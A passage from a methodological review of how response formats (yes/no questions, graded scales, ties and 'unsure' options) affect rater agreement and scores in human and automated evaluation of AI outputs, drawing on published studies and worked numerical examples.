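| Rating each turn from 1 to 5 | 19.9 minutes | 3.3 |
| Rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 2.8 minutes | 2.3 |
| Choosing the better of two conversations, or neither | 4.4 minutes | 0.8 |

The last column gives the number of pairs of chatbots that received significantly different judgements from annotators (at the 5% level), averaged over all the behaviours or qualities.

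A second annotator judged 100 of the conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was higher for most of the yes/no labels than for most of the ratings and comparisons, but agreement on the ratings and comparisons was low. In a follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), the SurgeHQ annotators' alphas average only 0.28 for whole-conversation ratings and 0.30 for comparisons. Among the yes/no labels, the alphas for antisocial and uninterpretable turns were very uncertain because chatbots hardly ever produced such turns.

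Part of the advantage of yes/no labels could come from judging one turn at a time, but annotators who rated single turns from 1 to 5 still agreed less than those who used the labels. However, the labels were also more specific than the qualities rated from 1 to 5. Instead of rating consistency, annotators using the labels said whether the chatbot had contradicted itself, contradicted the user or repeated itself.

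The yes/no annotators were also better prepared. For each task they labelled three practice conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and could continue only if they made very few mistakes on the last one. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the ratings or comparisons.

Their pilot studies offer a more direct clue. In the first, annotators worked through three tasks with four to nine yes/no labels each, and complained that they had too much to keep in mind. In the second, each task had one to four related labels. Among annotators with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The pilots were tiny, with two to six conversations, and the instructions also changed. Still, fewer response options can't explain this substantial improvement, because the labels were yes/no in both pilots.

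Higher agreement also didn't make the yes/no labels better at distinguishing chatbots. On average, they distinguished as many pairs as ratings of single turns did. Labelling invented or inaccurate facts distinguished all six pairs, while labelling antisocial behaviour distinguished none. Finch and colleagues kept the most useful labels for a final version that takes 15.2 minutes per conversation. That is still more than five times as long as rating the conversation as a whole, the method they continue to recommend for measuring overall quality.

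The follow-up study tested whether chatbot developers, SurgeHQ annotators, students who had taken part in the conversations and students who had not would reach the same conclusions about the chatbots. The differences between chatbots were more stable across groups when measured with 1–5 ratings than with two-way comparisons. The study didn't include the yes/no labels, so it doesn't show whether their higher agreement within one trained group would carry over to another.

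### Four ways to judge an image

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had people judge how well pictures from four image generators matched their prompts. They used about 1,000 prompts from existing datasets and 1,000 new ones designed to test skills such as counting. People judged the images in four formats:

- **Likert:** rate the match from 1 to 5.
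- **Word level:** mark each word of the prompt as matching the image or not.
- **Yes/no questions:** answer questions that a language model derived from the prompt, such as "Is there a cat?"
- **Side by side:** choose which of two images matches the prompt better.

The table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha for each format. The ranges cover the four generators, or the six pairs of generators for side-by-side judgements.

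| Format | Existing prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word level | 0.76 (0.66–0.82) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) |
| Yes/no questions | 0.66 (0.57–0.72) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
| Likert | 0.64 (0.36–0.78) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) |
| Side by side | 0.45 (0.39–0.54) | 0.55 (0.49–0.60) |

On the new prompts, both narrow formats had higher alpha than Likert ratings for every generator. On the existing prompts, Likert ratings had higher alpha than yes/no questions for two of the four generators, Muse (0.78 against 0.72) and SDXL (0.76 against 0.57). Yes/no questions had the higher average there only because Likert alpha was just 0.36 for SD1.5. Without that generator, the Likert average would be 0.73 and the yes/no average 0.66.

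In Gecko, side-by-side judgements had the lowest agreement, although they offered only two substantive answers. Raters also had to answer the broadest question, because they had to weigh every mismatch in one image against every mismatch in the other. This fits the idea that asking narrow questions matters more for agreement than offering few options. But all the narrow questions in Gecko were essentially binary, so the study can't show whether narrow graded questions would have produced as much agreement.

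Every format also let raters say they were unsure. The yes/no questions had two such answers, "I do not know" and "subjective", which the researchers counted together. They also had an option for invalid questions, so raters chose from five options, as many as the Likert scale has points. Raters often gave the unsure answers to yes/no questions, so narrow questions are evidently not always easy to answer. On the new prompts, about 31% of yes/no ratings were unsure, compared with about 3% of Likert ratings. On the existing prompts, the shares were 33% and 13%.

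Narrow questions can also be wrong. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", the language model generated a question about whether there were cars, apparently with "yes" as the correct answer. Pictures of empty bridges scored nearly perfectly on word-level and Likert ratings, but only about 0.5 on the yes/no questions. A good picture could therefore get a bad score even when raters agreed completely that it contained no cars.

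The choice of format sometimes changed which model came out ahead. On the existing prompts, word-level judgements put Muse significantly ahead of Imagen, side-by-side judgements put Imagen ahead, and the other two formats showed no significant difference. On the new prompts, all four formats put Muse ahead. Wiles and colleagues found far fewer such conflicts on the new prompts, perhaps because it is easier to judge whether an image contains five cats than whether it captures a long description of a scene.

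### Marking errors one at a time

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters' overall impression of an answer still influences them when they answer a yes/no question about a specific error. One group of crowd workers marked whether each of 900 texts contained any of ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5.

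Hosking and colleagues found that agreement on the yes/no questions ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. They measured it with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and is less affected than kappa when most answers are the same. A refusal is obvious, but a rater may have to look up several claims to find a factual error. The study gives no comparable figure for the overall ratings, so it can't show that marking errors was more reliable than giving overall ratings.

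The study does show that error marks and overall ratings measure different things. When the researchers used the error marks to predict the overall ratings, refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the information in the request had much less influence. A developer who collected only overall ratings could therefore miss a serious problem with accuracy.

The error marks also had problems. To check whether raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that answered a different request. Raters rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and internal contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. Apparently, raters who disliked a text were more likely to find other faults in it.

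A rater's overall impression of an output reduces the benefit of adding up many criteria, because it makes her answers correlate more strongly with one another than with another rater's. In the formula above, if w rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while b stays at 0.2, the correlation between two raters' totals over 15 criteria falls from 0.87 to 0.63.

Tone also affected how raters marked errors. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, and themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowd workers missed more factual errors than the researchers, especially in the authoritative texts. High agreement wouldn't reveal this problem, since the same confident tone may mislead most raters.

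### The same criterion with partial credit

Some benchmarks for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, score the same narrow criteria both as pass or fail and with partial credit. This comes closer to separating the effect of yes/no answers from the effect of more specific questions.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria written by experts for 101 research tasks. Nine experts and three language models judged whether reports satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. For the pass/fail version, the researchers counted "partly" as "not at all". Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did the same in *DRBench Pro* with 3,695 judgements of 12 reports.

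Both studies used macro F1 to measure how well language models matched people. For each category, this score combines the share of true cases the model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns that category. The results are then averaged across categories.

| Study | Language model | Macro F1, three verdicts | Macro F1, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.72–0.73 |
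| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56–0.57 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish between systems. The three agents they tested ranked in the same order with or without it. But judges in both studies gave verdicts on three levels, which the researchers later merged into pass/fail, so much of the improvement could come simply from having fewer options. Random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.50 with two. The figures also compare people with language models, not people with one another.

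The wording of the criteria can matter a great deal even when the response options don't change. Sharma and colleagues varied the wording while keeping the number of verdicts the same. Adding short examples to the criteria raised F1 by one to four points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, about as much as the difference between three verdicts and two. The rewritten criteria were longer and had more qualifications, but the judges agreed less about what they meant.

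Language models acting as judges show a similar pattern in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026). On questions with a single criterion, the gap between the highest and lowest of six judges' scores averaged 0.02 with two scoring levels and 0.09 with three or more. The paper warns that the two-level format largely guarantees this agreement, and the two groups also contained different questions. In a separate test on the same questions and answers, removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference when the judges had the official answer, so knowing what counted as correct seems to have mattered more than the scoring format.

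### Narrow questions with graded answers

Several evaluations of medical advice suggest that specific questions can produce good agreement even when raters answer on a graded scale instead of yes/no. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 answers about clinical cases on a scale from 0 to 24. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.972. The experts gave the same total to 235 answers, and most of the other totals differed by only one or two points.

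*Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model* allows a rough comparison of graded and yes/no questions. Reviewers judged dietary advice for people with recurrent kidney stones. Three graded criteria, including whether the advice followed clinical guidelines, had intraclass correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 for the average of three reviewers, which implies about 0.89 to 0.97 for a single reviewer. A yes/no question about safety had a kappa of 0.944. The graded criteria were therefore about as reliable as the yes/no question, although the coefficients aren't strictly comparable. One of the two systems was also much better than the other, and large differences between outputs raise intraclass correlations.

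*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) keeps the scale fixed at 1 to 10 and uses criteria of different breadth. Two language models judged 26 answers. The most concrete criterion was whether an answer combined findings from at least two papers, and the models' intraclass correlation on it was 0.81. Agreement was lowest on the most holistic criterion. We would expect this if specific questions were the main cause of the gain, but the criteria differed in subject as well as breadth. According to the paper, a causal claim would require the same criterion written at several levels of specificity.

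None of these studies makes that comparison with human raters. A clean experiment would randomly assign people two, three or five options for answering the same narrow question, and do the same for a broad question. The best guess is that specific questions and clear definitions account for much of the gain, because agreement changed substantially when only the wording or grouping of questions changed, and raters answered some specific graded questions very reliably. Khashabi and colleagues did compare yes/no answers with five categories on a single fixed question, and the system's overall score was no steadier from day to day with yes/no answers.

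Designers can use both remedies together. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of published evaluations, recommends both breaking broad concepts into specific items and defining each level of the scale with examples. Some benchmarks already grade narrow criteria. The tests in *Dr.Credit* (2026), for example, include one set of research questions with five-level rubric items and another with two-level items.

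### The price of a checklist

A rubric can only detect what its designer thought of. If the chatbot had also told the diabetic man to skip his insulin on days when he exercised, its score on the four criteria would not have changed. A rater giving an overall score from 1 to 5 could have marked it down for that.

The designer also has to decide how much each criterion matters. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a common method, which divides the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight of all the criteria. If the warning about low blood sugar has a weight of 3 and each of the other three criteria has a weight of 1, the chatbot's answer scores 2 out of 6 instead of 2 out of 4. Raters no longer disagree about how serious the omission is, but only because the designer has decided that for them.

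Easy criteria can make a rubric look more reliable than it is. Suppose raters always agree on 15 obvious criteria but only 60% of the time on five difficult ones. Overall raw agreement is then 90%, even though the five difficult criteria may be the only ones that separate good systems from bad. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts by a language model matched about 95% of the time, but most verdicts were that the criterion was met. The paper therefore reports agreement separately for uncertain criteria, which it defines as those that between 10% and 90% of responses satisfy.

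Yes/no criteria can be ambiguous too. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of students' research proposals, describes a criterion for whether metadata was available. The metadata was available in every proposal, and all the disagreement came from one rater who hadn't applied the intended check. Another criterion left it unclear whether something had to be good enough or just present. This is the same uncertainty about where to draw the line that makes graded scales hard to use, and a yes/no answer doesn't record it.

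Finally, adding up the answers discards information about which criteria were satisfied together. A research report that covers many topics briefly can satisfy as many criteria as one that covers a few topics in depth. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate the overall quality of 72 reports from 1 to 10. The count of satisfied criteria had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the researchers used the same yes/no verdicts but accounted for how the criteria related to one another.

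## Does offering "unsure", "tie" or "unknown reason" help or hurt?

Raters can be unable to choose an answer even when the question is narrow, as often happened in Gecko. An escape option lets them say so, but it also gives two raters one more way to disagree. Whether it helps depends on why raters choose it and how the researcher treats those answers.

A rater might have at least five reasons for avoiding a substantive answer. Take the chatbot that explained the blue sky correctly but added a false claim about the oceans:

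| Why the rater avoids answering | Example | Option that fits |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks the knowledge | She doesn't know whether the oceans colour the sky | "I don't know" |
| The question is ambiguous | She knows the claim is false, but not whether one error makes the answer "incorrect" | "Maybe" |
| The outputs are equal | Two chatbots make the same mistake | "Tie" |
| No listed reason fits | She knows what is wrong with the answer, but the list of faults leaves it out | "Other" |
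| She wants to save effort | Looking up the physics would take five minutes | Any of them |

A physicist could settle the first case, but the second needs clearer instructions. In the third case, "tie" is the right answer. If "unsure" is the only way to avoid picking an answer, the researcher can't tell these cases apart.

Researchers can offer "unknown reason" when raters have already decided that an output failed, or that one output is better, and must now explain why. A rater can be certain that a summary is bad and still be unable to name the cause. She chooses between "unknown reason" and every cause on the list, whereas "unsure" on a yes/no question is an alternative to only two answers. She may choose "unknown reason" because she sees no cause, only half suspects one, or sees two and can't decide between them. "Other" should mean that she knows the cause but the list doesn't include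 it, though raters may not distinguish it from "unknown reason".

### One set of judgements, three levels of agreement

Suppose two raters say whether each of 100 outputs is acceptable, and "unsure" is allowed. Both say yes to 40 outputs and both say no to 25. They give opposite answers on 5. On 20 outputs one of them is unsure, and on 10 both are. The researcher could report any of these figures:

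| What happens to "unsure" | Matches | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as a third category | 40 + 25 + 10 of 100 | 75% | 0.60 |
| The researcher drops every output with an "unsure" | 40 + 25 of 70 | 93% | 0.85 |
| Raters can't choose it, so they toss a coin | 40 + 25 + 15 of 100 (expected) | 80% | 0.59 |

(The kappas assume that the disagreements and the half-unsure pairs split evenly between the raters and between yes and no.)

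The raters perceive the outputs the same way in all three rows. The 93% is correct for the 70 outputs on which both raters had a view, but it leaves out the 30 they found difficult. In the last row, the raters agree by chance on half of those 30.

Removing the option therefore raises raw agreement from 75% to 80% without anyone judging better. Kappa, which depends on the categories as well as the raters, hardly changes. Forcing a choice raises raw agreement here whenever the raters would match on more than 10 of the 30 troublesome outputs. They would probably match on more than half, since people who are unsure often lean one way. If they matched on 70% of the 30, overall agreement would be 86%.

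The way "unsure" is handled also changes the score. On average each rater says yes to 47.5 outputs, no to 32.5 and "unsure" to 20. The acceptance rate is 47.5% if "unsure" counts as a failure, 59% if the researcher leaves those ratings out, and 57.5% if raters have to guess. A second laboratory with equally good raters could get a score more than ten points away from the original because it treated "unsure" differently.

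In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which examines why language models break required output formats, an automatic classifier and a human annotator sorted 100 failures by type and agreed on 69. The annotator had marked 20 of the failures as ambiguous. Excluding those raises agreement to 86.2% (69 of 80) without adding any matches. The paper rightly labels the higher figure as post hoc.

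### Guesses and low effort

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer "no opinion" as an answer. Those in favour argue that people otherwise invent opinions. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980) asked Americans about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

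The argument against offering a "no opinion" option is that people who could answer with a little thought will choose it instead. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys that tested this. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education, if the question came late in the survey, or if they were putting in little effort. If many of the extra answers given when the option was left out had been guesses, answers should have been less consistent over time, but they were not.

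Both findings probably apply to AI outputs, but to different questions. A crowd worker judging a claim about drug interactions is much like someone asked about a fictitious law, and forcing her to answer mostly produces guesses. If the question is whether a summary mentions a date, she can find out by reading the summary, and an "unsure" option may only let her skip the reading.

Raters also hesitate when they have no way to report it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses to each of 1,000 prompts, without a tie option. The text stayed blurred until a rater moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record how people read. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, and they read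 more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Some of their choices may have been nearly random, but a two-option format records these the same way as confident choices. Rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed, so it can be a sign of care as well as doubt.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

A rater who understands the question may also hesitate because she thinks two answers are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling this. In a forced choice, the rater must pick one answer. With a response set, she marks every answer she finds reasonable, so a yes/no question has three possible results: yes, no, or both.

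Forced choices don't show how many raters would have marked both answers if allowed. Suppose 35% of raters call a comment toxic and 65% call it not toxic. It may be that every rater would accept only the answer they gave. Or 20% might accept only "toxic", 50% only "not toxic", and 30% either, choosing between them by coin toss. Both cases produce the same forced choices, but in the second, half the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A moderator who removes comments that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic would keep this one in the first case and delete it in the second.

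Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, the missing information can't be recovered from forced choices unless the response options cover every combination of reasonable answers. A yes/no question would need a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

They then tested how much this matters for choosing an automated judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. They used eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as toxicity and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best and Mistral Small came seventh. Mistral Small came first when the models were measured against response sets instead, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

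However, the people in these datasets had only made forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model these people's response sets by assuming how often someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of probabilities based on how the language models behaved, and the models varied widely. For the fluency of summaries, the probability was about 0.1 for one model and 0.53 for another. Mistral Small is therefore the best judge only if the assumption about people is right. When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure selected judges nearly as well as response sets did.

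The experiment gives good reason to collect some response sets from raters, and about 100 pairs of forced-choice and response-set ratings were nearly enough to correct the rest. But it does not test whether raters agree more with one another when they can answer "maybe". Guerdan and colleagues also acknowledge that response sets may take raters more effort.

### Ties

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that in pairwise comparisons, the closer two models are in quality, the more often people call their outputs equal, as they should. Among the most evenly matched models, the median tie rate is 21.1%.

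Dropping ties discards evidence that two models are similar. Suppose model A wins 45 comparisons, model B wins 35 and 20 are ties. A's win rate is 56% if the researcher drops the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 45% if ties count against A. The paper compares these three treatments on real preference data. It concludes that separating closely matched models takes thousands of judgements whichever treatment is used, and that dropping ties gives the most optimistic estimate.

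Agreement is also higher when ties are left out. *ReFigBench* (2026) has people and an automated judge compare attempts to rebuild scientific figures in PowerPoint. When the person had a preference, the judge agreed 72.4% of the time. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement was between 51% and 53%, depending on how close the judge's two scores had to be to count as a tie. Chance explains only part of the drop, because kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.25 to 0.28 with ties and would be about 0.45 without them if each side won equally often. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), which concerns website quality, every automated evaluator also agreed more with people once the researchers left out ties. Both papers compare people with machines. Including ties might reduce agreement less between two people, because a machine that gives numerical scores will seldom produce an exact tie.

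People do differ in what they call a tie. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for automated judges, gives the share of response pairs that human annotators called equal. These are the percentages for four of its seven languages:

| Language | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 13.8 |
| French | 4.9 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 4.9 |
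| Hindi | 9.5 | 2.5 | 46.0 | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| Norwegian | 64.9 | 24.7 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 10.9 |

The many ties on safety make sense, because most pairs probably contain two harmless responses. But French annotators almost always rated paired responses equally natural and Hindi annotators almost never did, which is hard to explain by the responses alone. The annotators probably had different ideas of how large a difference must be before it counts. The French annotators also had the same tie rate for relevance as for overall quality, and wrote explanations of nearly the same average length for both (52.8 and 52.7 tokens), so they may have treated the two as one question.

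A tie option thus has its own cut point, between differences too small to matter and differences that count, and each rater decides where to put it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, one annotator never called a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, and the paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. That may be so, but raters who find it hard to see differences would both call more ties and rank the items less accurately, and removing the tie option would not help them see those differences.

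Some evidence suggests that people can break ties usefully when asked. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model that separates sounds in a recording, had raters score two outputs side by side and then state a preference as a tie-breaker. Agreement was higher than with scores alone or comparisons alone. The gap between the two scores also grew by about 0.15 points on average, perhaps because raters adjusted their scores to fit the preference they were about to state. Each item took about two minutes, compared with one for a simple comparison.

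### "Unsure" in safety ratings

Researchers often have to place "unsure" somewhere on a scale from "safe" to "unsafe". It has no natural position there, unlike a tie, which falls halfway between preferring A and preferring B. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses 1,340 conversations in which people deliberately challenged a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation as "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" on 25 aspects of safety. The researchers then combined each rater's answers about a conversation into one verdict, and a single "unsure" could make that verdict "unsure".

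If a rater is unsure about 2% of the time, independently on each of the 25 questions, she will be unsure at least once in about 40% of conversations (1 − 0.98²⁵). A long checklist with an escape option can therefore produce many undecided verdicts, even from raters who are nearly always sure of each answer.

For the statistical analysis, the researchers coded safe as 0, unsure as 1 and unsafe as 2. This makes sense when a rater finds a reply borderline. But if a rater chooses "unsure" because she didn't understand a political reference, the coding treats the reply as moderately unsafe without any evidence that it is.

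A large panel makes it easier to tell whether an "unsure" answer reflects the rater's own doubt or an unclear conversation or question. The smaller of the two datasets in *DICES Dataset* (2023) has 350 conversations with 123 raters each, or 104 after the researchers excluded 19. If two of the 104 are unsure about a conversation, the doubt is probably their own, but if 40 are, the conversation or the question is probably unclear. Evaluations with two or three raters per output have too few answers to show the difference.

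### Agreement on the verdict and on the reason

Asking why an output failed adds a second judgement to the judgement that it failed. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on both, using multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Two screeners first decided whether each question was usable, meaning that the supplied evidence supported exactly one answer and the reference answer matched it. They picked one of five reasons for each question they rejected. Each model response then went to two of six other people, who marked every reasoning step as sound or unsound and gave a reason for each unsound step.

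| Judgement | Items compared | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question usable? | 1,300 | 91.0% | 0.78 |
| Why is it unusable? | 322 | 79.2% | 0.70 |
| Is the step sound? | 12,101 | 95.1% | 0.73 |
| Why is it unsound? | 910 | 82.0% | 0.75 |

Raw agreement is 12 or 13 points lower for reasons than for verdicts. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only slightly lower for reasons on the questions, and slightly higher on the steps. People were therefore about as reliable at explaining failures as at spotting them, after accounting for the larger number of reasons to choose from and the lopsided verdicts.

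But Chu and colleagues could compare reasons only when both people had rejected the same item, which leaves out the most debatable failures. Of the roughly 1,500 steps that at least one person marked as unsound, both people rejected 746, or about half, for the same reason. The same was true of 255 of the 439 questions that at least one person rejected, or 58%. To count how often a model fails for a particular reason, raters need to agree on both whether an item failed and why, and they did so much less often than any row of the table suggests.

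Clear rules probably helped. When several reasons applied to a question, the screeners took the first one that fitted in a fixed order, starting with ambiguous wording, so they did not have to decide which problem was the main one. The drawback is that the order partly determines the results. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), an automated inspector looked for several kinds of failure in solutions to maths problems and found evidence of more than one in half of the wrong solutions. One kind, noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it, accounted for between 26% and 76% of failures, depending only on the order in which the classifier checked the categories.

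Assessing a suggested reason may be easier than choosing one. For *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) annotated questions about what characters in stories know, believe or intend. Pairs of annotators chose the same answer 82% of the time (kappa 0.75). When shown a language model's reasons for each answer, they agreed 86% of the time on whether the story supported the reason (kappa 0.77) and 95% on whether the reason, if true, supported the answer (kappa 0.83). The samples differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Chung and colleagues also split the escape option for answers into "multiple", "none" and "uncertain", which distinguishes questions with more than one good answer from those the annotator can't decide.

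In Beesetty's study, people agreed with each other about the causes of wrong solutions much more than they agreed with an automated inspector. Native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 solutions. Their kappa with the inspector was 0.93 on whether the answer was right but only 0.09 on whether the model had noticed and dropped a detail. A second native speaker of each language then judged the 142 wrong solutions. Leaving out those they called "unclear", the two groups of people had a kappa of 0.66 with each other on the cause. The inspector disagreed with them mainly because of its instructions. When the same language model received the people's definition, example and response options, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

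The "unclear" answers repeat the worked example with real data. The second group used the option for 21 of the 142 solutions. The first group had an equivalent option, "not sure", and nobody chose it in 179 judgements. Beesetty reports three of the kappas below, and the other figures follow from the counts in the paper:

| Treatment of the 21 "unclear" answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
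| Dropped | 83% | 0.66 |
| Counted as "no" | 84% | 0.65 |
| Replaced by coin tosses (expected) | 79% | 0.55 |
| Counted as "yes" | 73% | 0.47 |
| Kept as a separate category | 71% | 0.48 |

Counting "unclear" as "no" barely reduces agreement because the first group had answered "no" for 18 of the 21 solutions that the second group marked "unclear". Reviewers often seem to have chosen "unclear" when they had looked for this kind of error and not found convincing evidence of it. If so, forcing the second group to choose would have given better agreement than settling those answers by coin toss. That is a reason to leave the option out, at least for this question.

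### Would an "unknown reason" option help?

No published experiment appears to have given some raters an "unknown reason" option and withheld it from others judging the same outputs. The option could raise or lower agreement. Suppose two raters choosing among five causes agree on 70% of failures. Each then switches to "unknown reason" for 20% of failures and leaves the other answers unchanged. Agreement rises to 90% if they switch on the same failures and had disagreed on all of them. It falls to 30% if they switch on different failures and had agreed on all of them.

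Offering "unknown reason" raises agreement if raters are baffled by the same outputs, and lowers it if each has her own threshold for giving up. Suppose two raters name the same cause for 70% of failures, and each then uses the new option for 20% of them. If they use it independently of each other and of how hard the failure is to explain, both name a cause for 64% of failures and match on 70% of those. They also both choose "unknown reason" for 4%, so total agreement falls to 49%. If they both use it for the same 20%, the baffling failures on which they used to match only one time in five, they now match on all of these and total agreement rises to 86%.

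*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when an AI system should interrupt a conversation, comes closest to testing whether such options help. Two people read 120 passages of a model's reasoning and labelled the type of interruption intended, such as correcting a fact or supplying data. They could choose from five categories or "no clear type". One person chose "no clear type" seven times and the other once, never for the same passage. They agreed on only 38% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. Leaving out the eight passages where either person chose "no clear type" raises kappa only to 0.23. Most of the disagreement was about the boundaries between the listed categories, especially between supplying data and summarising a discussion, which an escape option doesn't address. However, dropping answers afterwards doesn't show what the two people would have chosen without the option.

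Annotators can also disagree about which leftover category to use. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, had two annotators sort 660 answers about capital cities into six categories. The annotators agreed on 656, and all four disagreements were between "invalid response" and "other answer". This is harmless when such answers are rare, but a long list of vague leftover options could easily become the least reliable part of a questionnaire.

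Merging the opt-out options after labelling creates a different problem. *HalluPrism* (2026) has three annotators label the source of errors in answers about images. They can pick one of three sources, or "mixed", "unclear" or "no failure". The paper calculates one kappa for all six labels and another that groups the last three together. Under that grouping, an annotator who thinks the model made no mistake counts as agreeing with one who is sure it did but can't say why.

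Raters may avoid giving a real reason even when the list has no "unknown reason" option. In a study by de Langis and colleagues, raters who compared chatbot responses also had to give a reason for each choice: "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" or "other". Because the task was to pick the more helpful response, "more helpful" only repeated the choice. A rater who couldn't explain her preference could select it and appear to have given a reason.

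Some failures come from a faulty question, which no list of model errors would include. In one of Beesetty's maths problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that some of the puppies had spots. The models solved the problem as written and got 11%, while the reference answer was 89%. The inspector blamed the models for dropping a detail in 27 of 32 such solutions, while the two groups of people did so in only 4 and 8. The reviewers could answer only yes, no or that they weren't sure, so they had no option for reporting a faulty question. One reviewer identified the missing spots in an unrequested note.

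## What do graded scales measure that yes/no questions miss?

Survey researchers have compared rating scales of different lengths since the 1920s, and many of their results favour longer ones. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person answered the same five questions, such as how prompt the service was, on eleven scales with between 2 and 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them answered everything again. These are the results for seven of the scales:

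| Response options | Correlation between first and second ratings | Cronbach's alpha | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 79.3 |

Cronbach's alpha, which differs from Krippendorff's alpha, measures how strongly people's answers to the five questions correlate with one another. It did not differ significantly between the scales. The two-point scale had a significantly lower retest correlation than scales with six to ten points, but not significantly lower than the five-point scale. People found the two-point scale quick to use but rated it very low for letting them express their feelings.

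A larger and newer study, *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), also found that longer scales were more reliable. It analysed a career-interest questionnaire that 3,434 Taiwanese school students completed on scales ranging from five points to a continuous slider. Among 371 students who each used three of the scales, reliability averaged over six types of interest was 0.72 with five points, 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. The gains slowed sharply after seven or eight points, although the slider, which other students used, had the highest average at 0.88. The study did not include a yes/no version. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was also lowest with four points (0.64–0.67) and highest with eleven (0.72–0.82).

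In *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, Lewis and Sauro give the usual explanation for why scales with more points tend to be more reliable. Reliability here means the variance of people's true scores divided by the total variance, which also includes random error. Adding points increases error because people can waver between neighbouring answers. But it also lets people with different opinions give different answers, and this increases the true-score variance faster than the error. Lewis and Sauro add that they know of no evidence that very long scales reduce reliability. Preston and Colman's results are some evidence, since their 101-point scale had a significantly lower retest correlation than their eight- and nine-point scales. However, people wrote down a number for the 101-point scale and circled one for the others, which may explain the difference.

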